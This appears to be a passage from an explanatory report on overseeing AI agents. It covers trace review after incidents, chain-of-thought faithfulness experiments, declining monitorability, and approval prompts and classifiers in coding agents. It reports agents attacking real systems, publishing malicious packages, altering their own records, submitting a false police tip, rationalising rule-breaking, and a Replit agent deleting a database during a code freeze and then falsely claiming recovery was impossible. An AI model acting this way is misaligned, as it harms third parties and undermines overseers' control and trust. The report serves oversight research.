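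AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It credits a project maintainer who refused the code and a member of the public who opened it only in an isolated environment. It also says several of the attempts came close to succeeding.

### Two delays and two kinds of signal

AISI took at most about three days to notice its agents' first unsanctioned action. Anthropic took about three months to notice the April incident, the oldest of those it found in July, and about seven months to notice the January run. In both organisations, almost all of the delay came before anyone looked at the traces, and people understood them quickly once they had a reason to open them. Anthropic took a day to find three incidents among 141,006 runs, and AISI took less than an hour to find the malicious code and shut everything down.

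AISI's alert also arrived while the agents were running, so the staff could still stop them. Anthropic started reading after its runs had ended. Of the four runs it describes in detail, one timed out, one used up its budget, one lost access to its target and one abandoned its attack. PyPI's security systems did more to limit the damage, removing the Mythos 5 package in less than an hour.

The two cases overlapped. Anthropic discovered the Mythos 5 intrusion on 24 July and published its findings on 30 July. AISI's agents, mostly using the same model, began their unsanctioned actions on 25 July. An earlier public warning might have led AISI to cut its agents' internet access, although OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July had not.

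Network traffic would have been a good early signal at Anthropic. The tests were supposed to be offline, so any connection to a public address showed that something was wrong, even without knowing the agent's reasons. Mythos 5 reached the internet at about action 30, about 50 actions before it wrote down its first clear suspicion. The monitoring would have had to include the target machines, because the research model got out through them. Anthropic says checking the connections beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

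At AISI, the same rule would have been useless because the agents were allowed to use the internet. Downloading a tool and posting malicious code can both appear in a network log as ordinary traffic to GitHub. Someone reading the agent's reasoning and messages could have told the two apart and acted before the agent used Tor. Reading them would also have helped with Opus 4.7, because an analyst who saw only the target's name in a network log could easily have mistaken the real company for the fictional one.

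A reader of AISI's traces could have justified stopping the run without knowing what the agent believed, because an agent's written plan to pass off its own comment as somebody else's is reason enough. The reader can also check such a plan against the agent's next few actions. The stated belief that "this is a simulation" is much harder to check, and AISI still cannot say when, or whether, the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

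Reviewers could also have used the actions alone to choose which runs to read first. In three of Anthropic's four incidents, the agent looked elsewhere after failing to reach or break into its assigned target. An error in some of AISI's prompts led the agent to think, wrongly, that no solution existed within the rules. AISI says agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed, so a search limited to failed or impossible tasks would have missed some of the misbehavior.

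### A false tip to the police

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed another set of unintended actions. In the best known, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that the model had been assigned to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page had a police form for information about the case.

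Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, in which the model claimed to recall seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene. The page contained no description. Anthropic's instructions ruled out logins, new accounts, purchases, personal data and destructive submissions, but did not forbid filling in and sending a form. The police system marked the tip as spam and nobody investigated it. The department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

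A reader could have caught this error without the model's reasoning, because the trace contains both the false statement in the form and the page that contradicts it. Network monitoring would have helped little, since the model was assigned to visit web pages. The September search might not have drawn attention to the tip either. Anthropic reported that it found no other incidents as severe as the four intrusions, and one message on a web form is much less serious than a break-in.

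The tip also could not be recalled once sent, so only a review before the harness submitted the form could have stopped it. Reading the trace two months later, or even two minutes, could at best lead to a correction and an apology.

### The cost of reading traces at scale

The obvious remedy, reading more traces sooner, is hard because there are so many of them. After the incident, AISI reviewed all 122 runs, which contained 212,840 messages according to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*. At ten seconds per message, a person would need almost 600 hours to read them. AISI therefore screened the messages automatically and had experts analyse the results. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute later scanned about 40,000 older transcripts, with close to four million messages, for behaviour it might have overlooked.

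METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and how about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. For the investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and worked with about 1,300 transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long (a million tokens is about as much text as seven or eight novels).

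The researchers had AI agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. OpenAI provided the computing for free; it was worth about $400,000, or around $300 per transcript. At that rate, the 9.2 million transcripts in the second stage of Anthropic's search would have cost nearly $3 billion. Most of those transcripts were probably much shorter, and Anthropic was looking for signs of an intrusion, while METR was reconstructing a complicated series of events. Even so, the comparison shows why a large search has to begin with a cheap filter, and why the choice of filter matters so much.

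The AI readers were also unreliable. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the researchers found hard to check. One missed a large amount of data when it prepared a chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. They often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. When one agent used stolen login details to submit a malicious code change with a harmless-sounding description, the AI reader's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR thinks a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that the investigation would have been impossible in six days without AI help. METR could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled it, since the same model had also taken part in the attack.

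The records had gaps as well. OpenAI could supply approximate start and end times for each run but not the time of each action, so METR had to estimate when an agent read a message or took a step. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity. METR also found that agents had altered parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts.

Like Anthropic, METR had trouble getting all the relevant transcripts. It began with about 285 that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later supplied a larger, overlapping set of 1,196, chosen with a simple text search for the agents' main message board. METR revised its report substantially as it received more data. Even a careful investigator may end up studying the wrong transcripts when someone else selects them.

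### Changes to live monitoring

Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but usually ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) announced a program that watches for attempts to probe or escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before the harness runs the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also built a similar program for its higher-risk training environments and extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

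Under this arrangement, a person no longer has to read the agent's reasons in time, because the program stops the run and the person finds out why afterwards. This suits a test, where a false alarm ends only one run. In a hospital, an automatic stop could interrupt a security agent halfway through its response to a real theft and leave the stolen account open.

Anthropic also asked the outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to monitor the models' reasoning, actions and network activity continuously. The monitor must be given the limits of the exercise, and it should alert a person and end the run if the agent oversteps them. This would have been important in the Opus 4.7 runs, where the real company and the fictional one had almost the same name. Anthropic also wants testers to confirm that each task has a solution and to phrase limits as instructions.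 If the internet connection turns out to be open, the instruction "you should not access the internet" still applies, but the statement "you do not have internet access" is false, and the agent may try to explain it away.

AISI is introducing monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions during an evaluation. It is also adding finer controls on what its agents can reach, and its staff will have to justify internet access for each evaluation. These controls should reduce the traffic a monitor has to check.

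The program Anthropic announced in August looks for escapes and unexpected connections, so it might not have detected the police tip, which a model submitted through a web page it was supposed to visit. When Anthropic disclosed the tip, it switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Bot Mutiny reports that access will stay off until the company confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these".

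## Whether an agent's stated reasons are the ones that drive its choices

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what drove the model's choice. In its July account of the intrusions, Anthropic assumed that the models' chains of thought were faithful. By 31 August, it had listed "motivated reasoning" as one of the problems, and for its September reassessment it tested the models' written reasons in several ways. Anthropic now thinks that Claude Mythos 5's stated belief that it was in a simulation was biased and perhaps not sincere. Claude Opus 4.7 seems to have acted on the reason it gave, but that reason was wrong.

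### Reading the reasoning and asking about it

Anthropic began by reading what each model wrote between actions. In the Mythos 5 run, 72% of these passages treated the latest tool output as part of a simulation, and 27% did not address whether it was real. In five places, the model wrote that its next step would work whether or not the internet was real. None of the five concerned a harmful step, but they suggest that this question influenced the model less than its frequent mentions of a simulation imply. This method is limited because a model may not write down everything that influences it.

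Another method simulates a person interrupting the agent. Anthropic cut the transcript off at a chosen action, added a question and sampled the model's answer. When asked whether its actions might affect real systems, Mythos 5 acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of answers shortly after it had decided to publish a malicious package. The share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1400. It jumped to about 40% after action 1690, when the harness replaced the long history with a shorter version. The internet was real throughout the run, so the answers depended heavily on what else was in the model's input. An operator who paused the run to ask this question would probably have been warned early on but reassured just before the model published the package.

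Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when the question was presented as a private note that no operator would read (27% of answers) than when it was asked in the ordinary way (13%). When the model admitted some risk and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the questioner pointed out that it had said it would not take this step against a real target, the model lowered its estimate to 1–2%.

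Questions can also draw out the answer that the questioner has in mind. Anthropic's question to the unreleased research model already described the bias, saying that the model had accepted evidence of a simulation and explained away evidence against one. The model conceded at least some bias every time, and in 28% of its answers it changed its mind and said the internet was real. Opus 4.7 said in 75% of its answers that it had permission to access the real company's system. When Anthropic asked who had granted that permission and whether it covered a real company, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. Such concessions are weak evidence of what a model was relying on when it attacked.

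### The same evidence without the history

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet at all by showing each tool output from the run to a fresh copy of the model, without the preceding history, and asking whether the output came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. During the run, the model had clearly judged an output to be real in only three places, which Anthropic reports as 1%. Three of 1,881 actions would be 0.2%, so the 1% presumably refers to a smaller set.

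Part of the gap comes from the design of the comparison. The copies had to answer the question, while the model in the run could ignore it, but leaving out the passages that ignored it raises the model's figure only to about 1.5%. More seriously, the copies had not read the task, which said there was no internet access and so gave the model in the run some reason to doubt signs of a real network. Anthropic also doesn't report how often fresh copies would mistake a simulation's output for a real system's. If they often did, the 79% would mean less.

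The research model is a closer comparison, because it spent part of its run testing whether the internet was real. Fresh copies of the model judged 66% of the evidence from that period to be real. The model in the run judged 31% of it real, 38% simulated and 24% ambiguous, and took no position on the rest. When Anthropic replayed the period, the model concluded 75% of the time that it was in a simulation, so its original mistake was typical.

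### Resampling with edited evidence

None of this shows whether the stated belief affected what the models did. To test that, Anthropic resampled the models from edited transcripts and had another language model count how often they still took the harmful action.

At action 67, Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan to upload the malicious package. If it went ahead because it believed the target was simulated, weakening that belief should have made it go ahead less often. Anthropic made the preceding tool output look more clearly real, for instance by adding genuine-looking certificate details, and re-ran the next five turns. The model wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of re-runs, up from 11% without the edit. But it still acted outside its test environment about 45% of the time, as often as without the edit.

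These figures also give a minimum for how often the model acted despite its doubts. With the edit, it acted in 45% of the re-runs and expressed no doubt in 12%. Even if it acted in every re-run where it expressed no doubt, in another 33% (45 − 12) it wrote that the target might be real and acted anyway. In one of these, it wrote "proceeding regardless".

The experiment does not prove that the belief was irrelevant. A remark that the target might be real can be a passing hedge, and the model may still have thought a simulation more likely. Such doubt did not stop the model from uploading the package. When Anthropic inserted a line stating that the machine was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of the re-runs it looked for a simulated way to do so.

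Other edits had very different effects on the three models:

| Model | Change to the transcript | What Anthropic counted | Without the change | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the permitted targets, placed last | Stops at once | 0% | 90% |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | Stops at once | 0% | 40% |
| Research model | A fictional name in place of the real company's | Stops within ten actions | 5.5% | 0% |
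| Research model | Its reasoning opens with a statement that the situation is real, instead of a neutral remark | Stops within ten actions | 14% | 100% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company has existed for years | Acts on the company's site | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the site that access is not permitted | Acts on the company's site | 69% | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | Acts on the company's site | 69% | 0% |

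Opus 4.7 had written that the company was real but part of the exercise. Further proof that the company was real changed almost nothing, while signs that it was off limits stopped most of the attacks. Most of the remaining 23% involved only reading, such as browsing public pages. The model therefore seems to have acted on its stated reason. Someone reading its trace could have used that reason to predict its behaviour, and could have stopped the attack by correcting the model's mistaken belief that it had permission. The model was unlikely to correct this mistake itself, since it questioned its permission in only 1.5% of re-runs.

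Written reasoning can influence actions: when Anthropic began the research model's reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, the model stopped every time. In the original run, it also stopped when it recognised a real company's name, but it stopped in only 5.5% of re-runs from that point. The original stop was therefore partly luck, which nobody could have learned from that transcript alone.

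The reminder to Mythos 5 lost more than half its effect after three turns of the model's own activity. Anthropic suspects that the model continues a course of action mainly because it is already on it. If so, the strongest influence on a step may be the steps before it, and a model is unlikely to state that as a reason.

Resampling has its own weaknesses. Edited evidence may look odd to the model, and in the longer re-runs another Claude model invented the tool outputs. Each re-run also begins partway through a run, so the model may be continuing harmful behaviour from earlier. Researchers could not check all of the grading model's labels, though a consistent grading error matters less when they compare two conditions than when they report a single rate. Despite its experience in July, Anthropic still trusts reading and follow-up questions most, because researchers have more practice in interpreting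 them. Unlike resampling, however, both methods depend on the model reporting its reasons accurately.

### Looking inside the model

Anthropic also examined the models' activations, the numbers that a neural network computes as it processes text. One tool turns activations into a paragraph of plain language. Another measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a particular word, such as "perhaps".

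The paragraph tool found a sign that the environment was real in 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where Mythos 5 had written, without expressing doubt, that the environment was simulated. The word tool found signs of uncertainty at 11.6% of positions in sentences that described a simulation, compared with 8.2% in similar sentences. Both results are consistent with unspoken doubts, but the difference in the word tool's results is small, and the paragraph tool's output can include fabrications.

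The tool also described some of the models' answers as rationalisations. Anthropic found a stable signal of this kind in 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless. In another test, the research model wrote in 225 of 300 answers that it would not proceed against a real target, but in 210 of those it carried on, usually arguing that the target was simulated. The rationalisation signal appeared in 10 of the 210, and Anthropic found no reliable signal in answers where the model treated the target as real and stopped. That comparison makes the signal more credible, but a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may only summarise the text the model was writing. Anthropic treats the activation results as weak support for its other findings.

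### How biased reasoning misleads a reader

Anthropic uses the term "biased reasoning" for a model's tendency to interpret evidence selectively, in ways that justify what it is doing. For example, when security companies' scanners installed Mythos 5's malicious package, the model took them for scripted characters in the exercise. Biased reasoning differs from lying, and Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading.

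A fluent argument of this kind can convince a reader because each sentence follows from the one before. Suppose the hospital's security agent had already decided to contain the account when it saw that eleven colleagues had signed in from the unfamiliar address. It might have written that the thief had probably stolen their passwords too. An analyst who read only the reasoning would see a careful investigation of a growing attack. To notice the problem, the analyst would have to look at the sign-ins and ask what else could explain them. Mythos 5's reasoning also persuaded an automated reader.

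Biased reasoning can also occur without any talk of simulations. Anthropic searched its training runs for milder cases, in which a model recognised a rule and then justified getting around it, and found them in roughly 2 to 4% of episodes. In the cases from Mythos 5's training, the model argued 42% of the time that the tests would not check for a violation, and 13% of the time that the wording left a loophole. It argued that the situation was not real in only 0.5% of cases. A reviewer who had learned from the intrusions to look for the word "simulation" would miss nearly all of these cases.

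Anthropic also built simulated versions of the intrusions, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. In each of those runs, it had written that either the systems or the people were fake. This pattern could mean that the belief caused the harm, or that the model produced the belief to allow itself to act. The belief was also correct in these tests, since the systems were simulated.

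Training can reduce the bias. Anthropic continued training an unfinished version of Mythos 5 with additional exercises, some of which were impossible and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. The retrained model's bias averaged 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged less than 2. They also nearly always acknowledged the bias when questioned about the older models' transcripts, while Mythos 5 acknowledged it in its own run only about 23% of the time. However, the newer models were judging other models' reasoning, which may be easier than judging their own.

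### Experiments with a planted cause

A model's explanation of an incident is hard to judge because nobody knows the true cause of its choice. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a cause. In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint towards a particular answer. Some hints were a remark that a Stanford professor favoured the answer. Others put the answer in the question's hidden data, or in a message claiming that someone had obtained it through unauthorised access. If a model switched to the suggested answer when the hint was present, the hint had very probably caused the switch. The researchers then checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint.

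Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39%. When the hint was the answer obtained through unauthorised access, the rates were 41% and 19%. In a second experiment, the researchers trained models in exercises that rewarded a wrong answer if it matched a planted clue. The models learned to exploit the clue more than 99% of the time, but in most of the exercises they mentioned it in less than 2% of cases. Some instead wrote elaborate arguments for the wrong answer.

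These results are from early 2025 models, so the rates may not hold for current ones. The hospital could still use the design by adding a "high severity" label to some alerts, checking whether its agent locks more accounts, and counting how often the agent mentions the label. If the agent locks more accounts but rarely mentions the label, the analysts would have evidence that its written reasons leave out something that affects its choices.

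The hint study also tested models in a setting where they could easily leave the hint out of their written reasoning, because a model can copy a suggested answer in a single step without working anything out in writing. The results don't establish whether models would omit their main reasoning as readily in a difficult task.

### When a task forces reasoning into text

Most language models are transformers, which process each token through a fixed number of layers. This limits how many consecutive reasoning steps a model can complete before it produces the next token. For a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper from July 2025, argued on this basis that a model working on a hard enough problem has to write some of its reasoning in a form people can read. According to TNW (2026), a technology news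 site, about forty researchers signed the paper, which called the ability to monitor this reasoning a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety.

The paper's case does not depend on the chain of thought being completely faithful. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. A chain of thought can help people monitor a system even if it leaves things out, as with the AISI agent that wrote down its plan for a fake supportive comment. A written plan to do harm is a good reason to step in, but a harmless explanation is a much weaker reason to let a run continue.

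Experiments at OpenAI supported this cautious optimism. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues found that longer chains of thought were easier to monitor. They also found that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results, had not noticeably reduced monitorability at the scale they studied. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models had little control over what they wrote in their chains of thought. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell quickly as models reasoned for longer. If a model can't easily shape its reasoning text when it tries, it is less likely to be tailoring that text to the reader.

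More recent models can do much more without writing anything down. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra took AISI's mathematics test without written working and solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model could only solve problems that would take the student about 6 minutes.

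*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested the model on a wider set of tasks. It estimates that, without written reasoning, Astra succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person about 15 to 40 minutes, though the figure could be as low as 8 minutes or as high as an hour. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly everything in the set. The team's earlier forecast, based on models up to April 2026, was that the figure would reach 30 minutes only by the end of the decade.

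These times describe how long a person would need for a task, not how long an agent's run lasts. An agent that works for ten hours still needs text to carry results from one stage to the next, especially when the harness shortens its history. But many of its decisions are small. A security analyst could decide within a minute that two sign-ins from distant places suggest a stolen password, and a model that can do 15 minutes of such work unaided doesn't need to write that decision down. The trace of a long task therefore probably contains the agent's overall plan, but even a very long trace may omit the reason for a particular step.

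Models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, so the text may still contain the reason for a small decision. But further training could change this habit.

### Whether visible reasoning will last

The OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) examined what makes reasoning disappear from the text. It measured how much a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control what that reasoning contains. Models that had become better at predicting text in their initial training could do more without written reasoning, as could models with certain design changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase a model's control over its written reasoning. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but expect chains of thought to become harder to monitor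 as models grow more capable.

The finding on reinforcement learning doesn't fully agree with OpenAI's result from March, in which control fell with more training after the initial stage. AISI's tests partly agree with both studies. 凤凰网科技 reports that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave the models explicit instructions, so the tests don't show how often models omit things on their own.

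This trend will be hard to reverse because better text prediction also makes models more useful. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of the link and urges AI companies to publish how much their models can do without written reasoning. draganover also mentions a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its data through the same layers several times. This design would allow more steps of reasoning before the model writes anything, which would weaken the argument from the fixed number of layers.

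The release of Astra in September led to a public dispute between signatories of the 2025 position paper. OpenAI's Tomek Korbak told The Stack, a technology publication, that he was "deeply worried" by the decline and that chain-of-thought monitoring had no good substitute. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, blamed "confused reporting" and said he wanted to prevent a race towards models that nobody can monitor, according to TNW. They disagreed about how much visible reasoning a developer had given up, though neither argued that it had become worthless. Outsiders cannot settle that disagreement without measurements from the company.

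Developers may be able to train models to write more informative reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for carrying information about the model's own output. This stage needs no human labels and no monitor to train against. It improved monitorability in all three tested models whose reasoning had deliberately been made less useful by earlier training. In models without this damage, it made the reasoning a better predictor of unsafe answers and more relevant to the final answer.

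But reasoning can predict an action without explaining it correctly. If an agent always writes that its target is simulated before it attacks, the remark is a useful warning even if that belief doesn't influence the choice. Training of this kind might make an agent's next step easier to predict without making its stated reason more trustworthy. An operator could still use the warning to stop the step, but would have to find the real cause before correcting the agent's reasoning.

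## Approval prompts and plan review in coding and web agents

Approval prompts are a common way to stop an agent before an error. The agent shows a proposed action and waits for a person to allow or refuse it, but the person may not understand the action or know why the agent chose it.

### What an approval prompt shows

When Anthropic published *Auto mode for Claude Code* in March 2026, Claude Code's default was to ask the user for approval before every file write and shell command. The user sees the command or file name, sometimes with a one-line purpose. The prompt rarely includes the sub-goal behind the command or the evidence for it, so the user has to look for those earlier in the session.

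In the invented hospital case, a prompt at step 6 might read "Lock account", followed by the pharmacist's user name and the purpose "contain compromised account". The best evidence against the lock, the sign-ins by eleven colleagues, would be two steps earlier, so an analyst could approve the lock without seeing it.

A user may not be able to tell what a command will do by reading it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle files, counts 31 reports in which the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to clear out old build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, which can be safe in one project and destructive in another, depending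 on which tools it runs.

### How often people approve, and what they miss

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* is the source of the widely repeated figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of prompts, but it doesn't give the number of prompts or users sampled. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the share at 97%, again without a sample size, so the two figures don't establish that users became less careful. Most proposed commands are probably safe, and a careful user would approve those too. One reason Anthropic suspects that users approve requests out of habit is that they reject 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of individual requests.

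Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. In June 2026, 5% of active command-line users had a rule that allowed any shell command. Another 43% had rules that allowed programs such as Python, which can run almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of working faster.

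In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in that code. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who did not, so awareness of the danger is evidently not enough to make developers check actions closely.

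Anthropic also had an outside vendor test how often people miss a dangerous command. The vendor gave 1,053 paid professional testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so 110 would have passed both checks.

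The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the test measured, and none of their own files were at risk. A developer working on a live database might check more carefully. Anthropic also published the result to support a change to its own product. Even so, the fall from 17% to 5% suggests that people read the fiftieth prompt less carefully than the first.

People do better with fewer and clearer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, including 7 that went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and spent about eight seconds on each prompt. This test was easier than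 Anthropic's because the prompts used plain language and more than a third of the actions were overreach.

For a second group in Yan's study, a model reviewed the actions first and sent participants only the ones it would not approve on its own. It sent them all seven cases of overreach, yet participants approved 46% of these. The prompts described each action neutrally. Participants might have refused more if the prompts had explained why the action fell outside the task.

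### A day with 500 prompts

The following example, with invented numbers, shows how much depends on the time per prompt. A developer receives 500 prompts a day, 5 of them for harmful commands. At 20 seconds each, reading them takes 10,000 seconds, or about 2 hours 47 minutes. Suppose that every 10 seconds of reading halves the chance of missing a harmful command. The chance of catching one after t seconds is then

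p(t) = 1 − 0.5^(t/10)

| Seconds per prompt | Reading time per day | Chance of catching each harmful command | Average caught, out of 5 | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 h 47 min | 75% | 3.8 | 76% |
| 10 | 1 h 23 min | 50% | 2.5 | 97% |
| 5 | 42 min | 29% | 1.5 | 99.8% |
| 2 | 17 min | 13% | 0.6 | over 99.9% |

Even the most patient developer in the table will probably approve something harmful. This is hard to detect from the approval rate, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of the prompts and someone who never read them would approve 100%.

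Removing safe prompts helps more than reading faster. If a filter cleared 450 of the safe commands and left 50 prompts, including all 5 harmful ones, the developer could spend a full minute on each and finish in 50 minutes. The chance of catching each harmful command would rise to 98%, so the developer would catch 4.9 of the 5 on average. But if the filter wrongly cleared one harmful command, the average would fall to 3.9, and careful reading couldn't catch that command because the developer would never see it.

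### Approval by risk, classifiers and reversible defaults

Claude Code's "auto mode" sorts actions by risk. Read-only actions, such as searching files, go ahead without review. So do edits inside the project folder, because the user can inspect and undo them through version control, which keeps earlier versions of every file. A language model classifier checks the rest, including shell commands and changes outside the project.

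The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot use them to persuade the classifier, and removes tool outputs because they may contain an attacker's instructions. Removing the explanations avoids the problem with Claude Mythos 5, whose reasoning persuaded an automated reader. However, the filtering also removes evidence. In the hospital case, the classifier would receive an instruction to deal with a suspicious login and a call that locks the right account. It would have no record that the pharmacist was on shift or that eleven colleagues had used the same address, because both facts came from tool outputs.

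In Anthropic's first published tests, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents. It missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions that went further than the user wanted, but this sample is too small to give a precise rate. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) does not clearly permit an agent to overwrite the project's history.

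When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision returns to the user. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans on 14 August 2026. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examines five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI and criticises both common designs. Some agents interrupted users constantly, while those with automatic reviewers gave users little insight into the decisions or control over them. Users can write standing rules instead, but Yan's third group, which did this, blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the group asked to approve each action. Participants in the third group could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for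 each of four kinds of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When prompted, they approved two thirds of the overreach. Yan recruited some of this group separately, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

*Shall We Approve?* presents Caper, a system that decides whether to approve a command based on the effects it observes. In one set of tests, each dangerous task had a harmless twin with the same request and the same command. Harmful outcomes occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% with six existing systems. Caper blocked 1% of the harmless twins, while systems that read only the text of a command blocked the twins along with the dangerous commands.

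Reversible defaults limit the damage when all of these checks fail. Version control makes code changes reversible, and backups or a separate test copy can do the same for a database. In Wu and colleagues' survey, more than half of the answers about what would justify more autonomy were requests for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible.

### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, an agent on the programming platform Replit deleted a database while working for Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, which runs an online community and events for software entrepreneurs. Making the agent's actions reversible by default would have protected the database. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the software. He had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to a report from The Register in the AI Incident Database's *Vibe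 coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). Screenshots he posted, which SFist (2025) describes, also mention an instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

The agent still deleted the live database, which had thousands of entries according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent admitted ignoring his instructions, called the deletion a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and said it had "panicked". It also told him that rolling the database back to an earlier version was impossible because it had destroyed every version.

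That last claim was false. In a post reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin reported that the rollback did work, while Fortune (2025) says he recovered the data manually. The Stack points out that Replit's guide described rollback as covering database changes. The false claim could have led Lemkin to give up on recoverable data. But nobody can use the database to check the agent's claim that it panicked.

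Lemkin's prohibitions were clear, but they were text in the model's input. The agent could still delete the live data, and nothing in the harness made it wait for his approval. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced an automatic separation between development and live databases. This separation would have protected Lemkin's data even if the agent had ignored every instruction. Masad also announced better rollback and a "planning-only" mode, in which users can work out changes with the agent without risking live code.

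### Reviewing the plan before any tool runs

A planning mode lets a person change a sub-goal before the agent acts on it. At step 2 of the hospital case, an analyst could have replaced "contain the account" with "find out whether the address is familiar". One such correction could help more than carefully reading every later approval prompt.

Microsoft's research prototype Magentic-UI builds on this idea. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe a lead agent, the Orchestrator, which directs other agents that browse the web, write code and handle files. The person stays involved in three main ways:

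- **Joint planning:** The Orchestrator writes a plan as a list of steps in plain language. The user can edit, add or delete steps, or ask for a new plan, and nothing runs until they accept it.
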